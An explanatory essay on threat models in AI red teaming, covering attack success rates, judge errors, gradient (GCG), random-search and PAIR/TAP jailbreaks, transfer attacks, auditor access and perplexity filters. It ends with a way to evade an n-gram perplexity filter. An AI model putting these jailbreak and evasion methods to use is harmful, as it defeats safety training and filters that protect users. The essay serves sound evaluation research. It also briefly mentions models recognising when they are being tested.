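# How the assumed attacker limits what AI red teaming can show

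## What is a threat model, and why does a red-team result depend on it?

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people who own or oversee it, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American military planning. In the 1960s the armed forces had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security later adopted the idea, with red teams of skilled hackers trying to break into a network by the methods a real intruder would use. AI developers then borrowed it too. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise up to that time.

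In a red-team exercise, testers usually write to a language model, a program that responds to text with text, and try different approaches until it produces something its developer trained it not to produce. People use the term "red teaming" loosely. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but they knew of no best practice for it (CSET, 2025). People in the field also use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing what a system can do.

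Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text where the model will read it, so that the model acts against the person it is working for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant, which often cannot tell instructions from data, shows the user a malicious link.

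### Attack success rates and judges

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a response that a judge counted as harmful. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. For *n* requests P₁ … Pₙ and the model's responses R₁ … Rₙ,

ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ),

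where J is 1 if the judge counts the response as a success and 0 if not.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries the attacker had at each request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and another scored 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The second drew only one response. The two figures measure different things, because a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a smaller Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, fifty times each, at a setting that makes the model's wording very random. For 83% of the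 requests, at least one of the fifty responses counted as a success.

Judges also make mistakes. Write α for the true share of successes, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. The rate one should expect to see is then

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose two systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the expected rates can be 60% and 46%, even though the systems are equally safe.

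Something similar happens with real judges. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight commonly used judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under a single attack. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator arrived at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, but these labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Llama 3 looked more robust than the other model under one judge and less robust under another. Part of the reason was that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals as harmful content, mostly when the requests were about bombs and other weapons.

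### What a threat model fixes

The criterion of success belongs to a larger set of assumptions, the threat model: a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and do, and what they can spend. CSET offers the comparison of a bank that hires a team to test its vault. Lockpicks and rope are the right kit for testing the building, and personnel files are the right kit for testing whether a smooth talker can get an employee to open the door. A team with the wrong kit may find nothing and leave the bank with a false sense of security. For a language model, the threat model has to settle at least six things:

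- the goal: which harmful outcomes the attacker is after, and what counts as reaching one;
- the access: typed text only, a programming interface with extra settings, or the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour;
- the form of input: any string of characters, only text that reads naturally, or a document planted for the model to find;
- the number of turns: one message, or a conversation in which the attacker can react to replies;
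- the budget: queries, computation, money and working time;
- the knowledge of the defence: whether the attacker knows which filters stand in the way and can tune an attack against them.

Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this idea by defining a threat model as a triple (s, D, C), where s is the true criterion of success, D is a probability distribution over harmful requests, and C is the set of conditions under which the attacker works. The goal in the list above covers s and D, and the other five entries belong to C. In practice, testers replace s with a judge that approximates it, and D with a list of requests that they hope resembles a sample from it.

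Access is the easiest part of a threat model to rank. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy led by researchers at Bloomberg, orders attacks by the access they need. The lowest level is the text box of a finished application, which anyone can use. The next levels are the settings of the programming interface, some of which leak the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the outside sources the model consults, such as search indexes and web pages. The highest levels are the model's internal activity and its training data, which Verma and colleagues expect only insiders or state-level actors to reach.

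*GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an AI system trained to carry out prompt injections, sets out its threat model in some detail. The attacker may change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, but never the user's own instruction files. It may query the target model only a limited number of times. The developers usually insert each attack at a fixed place themselves, so that the attacker cannot win by breaking the rules. They meant these limits to represent a realistic attacker, but the attacker sometimes sees the target's whole sequence of actions and often the probabilities behind its words. Someone planting text on a web page would seldom see either.

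Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, mostly from industry, and 104 research papers, but they did not count how many left the threat model unstated. Their wording suggests that some did, since they write that exercises differ in their choice of threat model "if one is specified" and sort the papers by the threat model "implied or specified" in each. Among the six exercises, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Some papers assumed an attacker who can only send prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data or who owns a second copy of the model without safety training. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while testing before release reportedly lasted six or seven months in two of the exercises. Feffer and colleagues add that some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever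 kind of harm was easiest to produce.

One part of a threat model is the definition of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate, 23 do not define harm, and only five develop their own definition.

Such gaps matter because how the goal is stated can change the result even when nothing else changes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 45 versions of the instructions against five target models, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. They conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its testers were not told to look for.

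### Two questions and one inequality

People use red-team results to answer two different questions. The first is whether a real person could misuse the system. That depends on which attackers exist, what access they can get, and everything that stands between them and harmful help, including filters and account bans. The second is what the model's own worst behaviour would be across all the inputs it could meet, whatever their source. A string of nonsense characters that took weeks of computation to find may matter little for misuse, if criminals have easier routes, but still be evidence about the model. An innocent question that any customer might ask matters for both if it draws out dangerous advice.

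A little notation shows what a result obtained with one attacker implies about another. Let A be the set of everything a given attacker can do: every input, conversation or alteration within their access, knowledge and budget. For each attack *x* in A, let h(x) measure the harm that follows. (Models choose their words partly at random, so h(x) can stand for the worst harm that occurs with at least some fixed probability.) The worst that this attacker can bring about is

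W(A) = max h(x), taken over all x in A.

Now let B be the set belonging to a better-equipped attacker, who can do everything in A and perhaps more. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

if A ⊆ B, then W(A) ≤ W(B).

Suppose a red team with the means in A finds an attack that causes harm of level *t*. Then W(A) ≥ t, and therefore W(B) ≥ t, so every attacker at least as well equipped can also cause harm of that level. If nothing in B can cause harm of level *t*, then nothing in A can either, so a proof that a strong attacker can't cause that harm also covers all weaker attackers.

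The testers try a finite set T of attacks drawn from A, so the worst harm they observe, the maximum over T, is a lower bound on the worst case, W(A). CSET likewise says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A long and skilful search that finds nothing is still some evidence that the system has no weakness, and how much depends on the budget and on whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defence.

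The inequality holds only if attacker B can do everything attacker A can, and many pairs of attackers don't meet this condition. For example, a scammer who plants instructions in an email cannot hold a conversation with the assistant, and the assistant's own user may have no way to slip text into it disguised as someone else's message. Neither attacker has all of the other's capabilities, so a result for one implies nothing definite about the other.

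### Three attackers and a hundred requests

Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and hires three red teams. The first works as an ordinary chat user. The second uses the programming interface, which lets it do everything a chat user can, adjust settings and see word probabilities. The third has the model's weights and, we assume, can also rebuild the chat product and the interface exactly. Each team after the first can therefore try every attack available to the previous one.

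The chat team succeeds on 6 requests. The interface team succeeds on 20, including only 4 of the chat team's 6. The weights team succeeds on 70 but misses 3 requests that another team managed. By construction, five requests ask for the contents of a private document that neither the model nor any of the attackers has ever had, and eight others require the model to run a program, which it cannot do in the chat product.

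| Attacker | Successes found by own team | Requests open to this attacker: at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | 6 | 6 | 87 |
| Programming-interface user | 20 | 22 | 95 |
| Holder of the weights | 70 | 73 | 95 |

The interface team found 20 requests, but the figure for its attacker is 22, because anyone who can do what the chat team did could also succeed with the 2 it missed. For the same reason, the weights team's 70 becomes 73. The private document lowers the ceiling for every attacker, since even the strongest cannot extract it. The missing program-runner lowers it only for the chat user, because attackers with more access may be able to do what the chat user cannot.

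For the chat user, the evidence shows only that somewhere between 6 and 87 of the requests could succeed. The report would give a success rate of 6%, which a reader might wrongly take to mean that the system is 94% safe. The weights holder's 73 successes do not raise the lower bound of 6, since those attacks may depend on means that a chat user lacks. They do rule out the possibility that the chat team failed because nothing could make the model give such help.

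How the developer should use these numbers depends on the question it wants to answer. If only the chat product is on sale and the weights are secure, the first row is the most relevant to misuse, and the severity of the 6 successes may matter more than their number. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the third row is the most relevant to misuse. The third row is also the widest search for the model's own dispositions, but the team may have produced some of those successes by changing the model, and it is debatable whether these reveal the original model's dispositions or ones the team introduced.

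The observed success rates don't have to rise with access. If the weights team had worked for one afternoon and the chat team for six months, the chat team might have found more. This wouldn't contradict the inequality, which ranks attackers by what they could achieve rather than by what a particular team achieved.

### From bounded pixels to unbounded text

Earlier research on attacks against AI had a standard limit on which inputs to search. It usually concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the convention, in which the attacker starts from a picture and may shift each pixel by only a small amount, typically at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The picture still looks the same to a person, so a change of label is plainly an error. The field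 needed some such limit because a larger change can alter the correct label. If the attacker replaces the cat with a dog, for example, "dog" is the correct answer.

Once researchers agreed on the set of permitted changes, laboratories could compare defences, and automated searches found worst cases more reliably than people did. For some defences, researchers could prove that no permitted change would alter the label, which a search alone cannot do. Everyone understood that the set was artificially small. By the inequality above, a classifier that fails against tiny changes also fails against any attacker with more freedom, while one that withstands them may still fail when the attacker rotates the picture. Rando and colleagues call robustness to tiny changes a necessary but not sufficient condition, and note that even this "toy" problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work.

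There is no comparable limit on inputs to language models, because instructions for making a weapon are unwelcome whatever the user typed to get them. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. Many also let the attacker retrain the model. This would have been pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can train one to give wrong answers, but a person who retrains a language model until it gives dangerous help has obtained that help. Allowing any input also lets in empty successes, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied.

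The larger set is also much harder to search. Text comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot adjust it in tiny steps like the value of a pixel, and Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts still found worse failures than automated methods did. They warn that newer models may be harder to break on average with hardly any improvement in the worst case. They also present the opposing view, which has some merit, that real attackers respect no limits, the pixel problem was only ever a stand-in, and the field may have been right to move on from it. They propose that researchers state in each paper whether they are studying a real-world vulnerability or a scientific question. For a real-world vulnerability, they think demonstrating clear harm is valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For a scientific question, they recommend small, formally defined problems,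 so that two laboratories can again use the same set of permitted attacks.

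## What does access to a model's gradients add?

A red team looking for a harmful input can't try every possibility. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A search therefore depends on how much the attacker learns from each attempt, which depends on the attacker's access to the model.

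An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how each possible small change to the input would alter the output. Some black-box attackers can see output probabilities, so each attempt gives them a number, such as how likely the model was to begin its reply by agreeing. Others see only the text the model wrote.

Suppose a change of wording raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An attacker who sees only the model's text will almost certainly get a refusal both times. An attacker who can also read the output probabilities will see the hundredfold increase and keep the change. With the weights, an attacker could have used gradients to estimate beforehand which changes were worth trying.

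### Gradients: Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models. GCG adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in the paper's main experiments, to the harmful request, and its search adjusts only the suffix.

The search needs a quantity to optimise. A harmful request has many possible answers, and the attacker doesn't know which one the model would give. GCG therefore aims only at the start of the reply, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. A model that has begun this way tends to go on and answer. If *x* is the whole input and y₁ … y_H are the tokens of the agreeing phrase, the search tries to minimise

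L(x) = −log p(y₁ … y_H | x).

The phrase restates the request because a suffix could also get the model to agree by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

Each step of the search changes one token of the suffix:

1. For each of the 20 positions, compute the gradient of L. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how L would change if that token stood there.
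2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, run the model on each, and measure L exactly.
4. Make the swap that gives the lowest L, and start again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 runs of the model at each, so a suffix for one request took 256,000 runs, plus the gradient calculations. Measuring every single-token swap exactly would take about 640,000 runs at each step. Gradients make most of those runs unnecessary, but the attacker still has to check the gradient estimates by running the model.

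To make one suffix work on many requests, the search sums the losses for 25 requests, adding each new one once the suffix succeeds on the earlier ones. A suffix made this way for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded on 84% of 100 requests the search had not used. For Vicuna, an open chat model with weaker safety training, the figure was 98%.

Zou and colleagues also tried three older gradient-based methods, which scored 0%, 1% and 35% on the same Llama 2 test. AutoPrompt, which scored 35%, used the same number of steps and model runs as GCG. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks a single position at each step before looking for replacements. A tester who had the weights but knew only the two weakest methods would have found almost no successful attacks on Llama 2.

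GCG probably missed a good deal as well. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests against Llama 2, they succeeded on 56%, well below the 84% that one shared suffix achieved. The shared suffix would have been a permissible answer in the separate searches too, so unless the two sets of requests differed greatly in difficulty, many of those searches failed although a working suffix existed. (The shared search did use more computation, since it had to test each candidate on up to 25 requests.)

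### Probabilities: random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, jailbroke models without using gradients. They put each request in a manually written template, sometimes adapted to the model, and added a suffix. Then they changed part of the suffix at random, checked the probability that the reply would start with a word of agreement, and kept the change if that probability rose. APIs that return probabilities usually do so only for the few most likely tokens, so a good template also helps by getting the word of agreement onto that list.

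With restarts, this method succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. It did the same against a model that other researchers had trained to withstand GCG.

The comparison with GCG's 84% is imperfect because the requests, the judge and the number of attempts all differed, and people had put a lot of work into the template. More access can still only raise the worst case, since anyone with the weights can also run a random search. But the result does mean that the success rate of a published white-box attack isn't an upper limit on what attackers with less access can achieve.

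A provider can close this route by no longer returning probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models did not return them, and Andriushchenko and colleagues instead attacked those models by reusing suffixes from another model or by using an interface feature that let them write the opening of Claude's reply.

### Text alone: one model rewriting prompts for another

An attacker who sees only text cannot measure small improvements, so they need better guesses. PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a second language model to write them. This attacking model writes a prompt intended to obtain the harmful answer, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. The attacking model then reads the prompt, the reply and the score, writes down what to improve, and tries again. When PAIR succeeded,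 it often needed fewer than twenty queries.

TAP (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, *Tree of Attacks*, 2023) turns this single line of revisions into a tree. The attacking model writes several variations of each prompt. Before these reach the target, an evaluating model discards those that have drifted from the original request, which saves queries. The target answers the rest, and only the prompts with the highest scores go on to the next round. TAP succeeded on more than 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but only about 4% against Llama 2.

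PAIR needs about twenty queries where GCG needs 256,000 model runs, but every PAIR query goes to the target and may lead to a ban. GCG's runs take place on the attacker's own computers, where no provider can see them. The Llama 2 results also show that no ranking of the methods holds for every model. A red team that used only TAP would have reported Llama 2 as far safer than GPT-4o, while one that used GCG or random search would not.

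### Why gradients are less reliable for text than for images

White-box attacks, which use a model's gradients, could generally break an undefended image classifier completely, whatever its size (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*). Researchers could therefore treat the result of such an attack as a reasonable estimate of how robust the classifier was.

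A gradient is a slope, and it predicts well only close to the point where the attacker measured it. With an image, the attacker can stay close to that point by making tiny changes to thousands of pixels. The predicted effects of these changes roughly add up, and the attacker can measure the slope again after every step.

Replacing a token is a discrete change, so the gradient at the old token may poorly predict the effect of the new one. One word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two swaps that each help may cancel out when combined. GCG therefore has to test 512 candidates at each step.

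In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the search was weak. They built test cases where they knew from brute force that some input would produce the unwanted output. The text attacks of the time often failed to find it. They then attacked models that accept pictures along with text, using gradients to adjust the picture, and succeeded easily. These models had much the same kind of safety training, so the difference came mainly from whether the attacker could change the input in small steps.

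GCG appeared about a month later and was a large improvement, but in 2025 Schwinn and colleagues, like Rando and colleagues, still judged automated attacks on language models weaker than skilled people. They point out that this removes a useful check on whether a test works. In image research, an attacker with no limits could simply swap in a different picture, so if the attack failed to fool the classifier, the test had to be faulty. With language models, even an unlimited automated attack may fail, so researchers can't conclude from a failure that the test is faulty.

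With access to the weights, evaluators could in principle also prove that a model is robust, as has been done for some image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues report that most methods for such proofs did not scale even to large image datasets, and that the size of language models and the complexity of natural language make the problem harder.

### Transfer from open models to closed ones

An attacker who cannot get one model's weights can usually get another's. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a prompt that works on an open model, then tries it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues made three suffixes using the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them with 388 requests on the commercial models of 2023.

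| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best single suffix | 47.4 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth, made by joining them, did. The PaLM 2 figures are also somewhat inflated, because that model had eight chances to answer each time.

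It isn't obvious why a string fitted to one model should work on another. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. They also found that transfer improved during the first part of the search and then declined as the suffix overfitted to the models used in the search.

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreaks across 20 open models and found that transfer was more common between models that represent harmless text in similar ways internally. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers increased transfer between the two. This matters to companies whose models' outputs other people use as training data, because an attacker can develop jailbreaks on an imitation before trying them on the original.

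*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), however, found that GCG suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were much harder to break than models trained only to imitate examples, even when the search for suffixes ran directly on them.

Few public measurements cover the newest models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, head of the security company Gray Swan AI, discusses jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson co-wrote the GCG paper, so this may refer to the 2023 results. The summary of the interview gives no success rates.

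An attacker who can only send text to a closed model may still have used gradients from an open model to find a prompt that transfers to the closed one. The closed model's provider sees only the finished prompt, not the search that produced it. A threat model for a chat product should therefore specify whether the attacker may practise on open models. Otherwise, testers may assume an attacker weaker than one who can rent a graphics processor and run the search on an open model.

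### Who has white-box access?

The developer of a closed model has its weights, as would anyone who stole them, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Open-weight models are common, and researchers say China's embrace of them is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI capability, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

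Most people with the weights have little need for GCG. A thief who wants harmful help can retrain the stolen model, which is usually easier than searching for a suffix. Gradient attacks on inputs are more useful to someone who wants to influence a copy that belongs to somebody else. Suppose a shop builds its customer-service agent on an open model. An attacker can download the same model, use it to search for a suffix, and put the suffix in a message that the shop's agent will read. The attacker cannot alter the shop's copy but has its exact gradients if the shop has not trained it further.

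### Should auditors have the weights?

Outside auditors' access is the most open to debate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving them more. It argues that auditors who can only send queries see how the model behaves on the inputs they thought to try, but have no good way to tell why it behaved that way or whether it would do so on other inputs. White-box access lets auditors run searches guided by gradients, attack the model's internal activity, retrain the model to reveal abilities that refusals hide, and study its internal workings directly. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which can show auditors where to look.

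More access cannot make an audit weaker, just as it cannot make an attack weaker, except by taking up time. Schwinn and colleagues, who include Casper, give another reason for access, drawn from computer security. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known, so a test that relies on the attacker's ignorance measures the wrong thing.

Security is the most serious objection. Each additional person or computer with access to the weights makes a leak more likely, and a leak cannot be undone. Developers also worry about trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. Auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers, which would return gradients or other measurements but never the weights, or they could work on site in a secure room. Contracts could cover confidentiality, as they do for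 financial auditors. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because an interface that returns detailed enough measurements can itself reveal something about the model.

The other objection is cost. Someone has to build and maintain the interface, and a search of 256,000 runs is far more expensive on the largest models than on one with 7 billion parameters. Auditors also need to know how to use the access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made the related point in October 2026 that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

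Gradient attacks work poorly on text, which slightly weakens the case for white-box audits. If better jailbreaks were the only benefit, an auditor might do as well by hiring skilled people and asking for output probabilities. The stronger reasons for white-box audits are that auditors can retrain the model, study its internal activity, and read the developer's documents. A black-box auditor can't replace any of these with more queries.

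### What embedded evaluators received in late 2026

Evaluators have often worked somewhere between the two extremes. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and it could read the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

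*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that outside access is still insufficient for three main reasons: some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before release, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is in a test. Access to gradients would not address the first two.

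In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are to see this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and may use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

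METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Deep access can therefore help evaluators learn more without letting outsiders check what they learned.

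OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

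Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement starting in early December. Transluce staff can query a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read raw chains of thought, safety documents and many transcripts from training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They cannot publish results about internal-only models. The terms don't mention weights or gradients, and Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

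Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

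Much of what these agreements add is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. This may be the more useful kind for judging a company's safety practices, but it doesn't show how the same models would hold up if an outsider attacked them with gradients.

### What success and failure show at each level

For misuse, the access needed to use an attack matters more than the access needed to find it. GCG requires the model's weights, but it produces a suffix, a line of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. A developer that finds such a suffix should try it in the finished product with all the filters on. If it works there, any chat user who gets hold of it can do the same harm, and the remaining question is how likely that is. If the filters stop it, its success against the model alone is still evidence about the model, but not yet evidence that the product can be misused.

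A success with PAIR or TAP needs no such second test if the red team attacked the product itself. It shows that someone with an ordinary account and a second model could obtain the answer with a few dozen queries. A success that relied on output probabilities shows that customers of the interface could also obtain the answer while the provider returns those probabilities.

Failed attacks are more informative when the testers had more feedback. A team that sees only the model's text can report only that the model refused every time. If the team can also read the model's probabilities, it can report how close the attacks came to succeeding, which separates a model that was nowhere near agreeing from one that a slightly longer search might have broken. Either way, the team learns little about an attacker who practises on open models unless it tried that too.

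A successful suffix proves that the unaltered model gives harmful help on at least one input, but it doesn't show how common such inputs are. GCG keeps the best result of a quarter of a million trials, which is usually gibberish that no ordinary user would type. A PAIR prompt is closer to the text a model receives in normal use, so it is better evidence about everyday behaviour, although it also comes from a search for the model's worst behaviour.

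A failed gradient attack is good evidence of robustness if the search is reliable, as it was for images. For text, testers first have to show that the search is reliable. They can do this as Carlini and colleagues did, by running the attack on cases where they already know a harmful input exists. If the search cannot find those inputs, its failure on a new model is no evidence that the model is safe.

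## Does it matter whether an attack reads like ordinary text?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and similar searches usually produce text that no person would write, full of broken words, stray punctuation and scraps of code. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that nothing in GCG's objective rewards fluency. Very few possible strings are readable, so a search that doesn't select for readability will almost always produce an unreadable one.

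This affects what a red team can conclude from a success, because providers can detect gibberish fairly easily and ordinary users don't type it.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50 given the text before it, the perplexity would be 50. Gibberish scores far higher. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

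*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two such filters, one that scored the whole prompt and one that scored it in chunks of ten tokens. Scoring in chunks helps because a long, ordinary instruction can dilute a short suffix's effect on the whole-prompt score (*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, 2025). The filters caught nearly every GCG prompt on five open models, but they also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

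Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They added a term for perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity,

where α sets how much weight the search gives to low perplexity. At α = 0.1, only 20% of the attacks got past the chunked filter. At higher weights, the attack succeeded less often than harmful requests with no suffix at all. Jain and colleagues thought that evading such a filter could prove difficult even for an attacker who knew everything about it, but they left open whether better search methods would change this.

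*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a toy task in which the defence only had to stop a model from writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated the original attacks from natural prompts. After the attacker adapted to the filter, the attack prompts had much lower perplexity than the natural ones.

### A limit based on pairs of tokens

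To pass filters like these, attacks had to be readable, but each research group measured readability differently. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed making readability part of the threat model, so that an attack counts only if it passes one fixed filter. This would make attacks on language models comparable, much as a limit on pixel changes did for image attacks.

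Their filter uses no neural network. It relies on counts of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and code. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(a) is the number of times *a* occurs. Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a very small probability instead of zero.

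The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven neighbouring pairs, with probabilities P₁ … P₇, and the perplexity of the window is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

The filter rejects a prompt if any window scores 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows of ordinary text would pass. About 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions also passed.

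The filter averages over the window, so an extremely unlikely pair can pass if the other pairs are likely enough. Suppose six of the seven pairs have a probability of 0.01 and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion. The product of the inverses is 100⁶ × 10⁹ = 10²¹, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is 1,000, so the window passes. If all seven pairs instead have a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity is 100,000 and the window fails, even though each pair is ten thousand times more likely than the one-in-a-billion pair.

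| Pairs in the window | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.01, one at one in a billion | 1,000 | Passes |
| Five at 0.01, two at one in a billion | 10,000 | Passes |
| Four at 0.01, three at one in a billion | 100,000 | Fails |
| Seven at 0.00001 | 100,000 | Fails |

The filter therefore accepts text with a typing error or an unusual name but rejects text that is odd throughout. An attacker can exploit this by spacing out the strange pairs and putting common ones between them.

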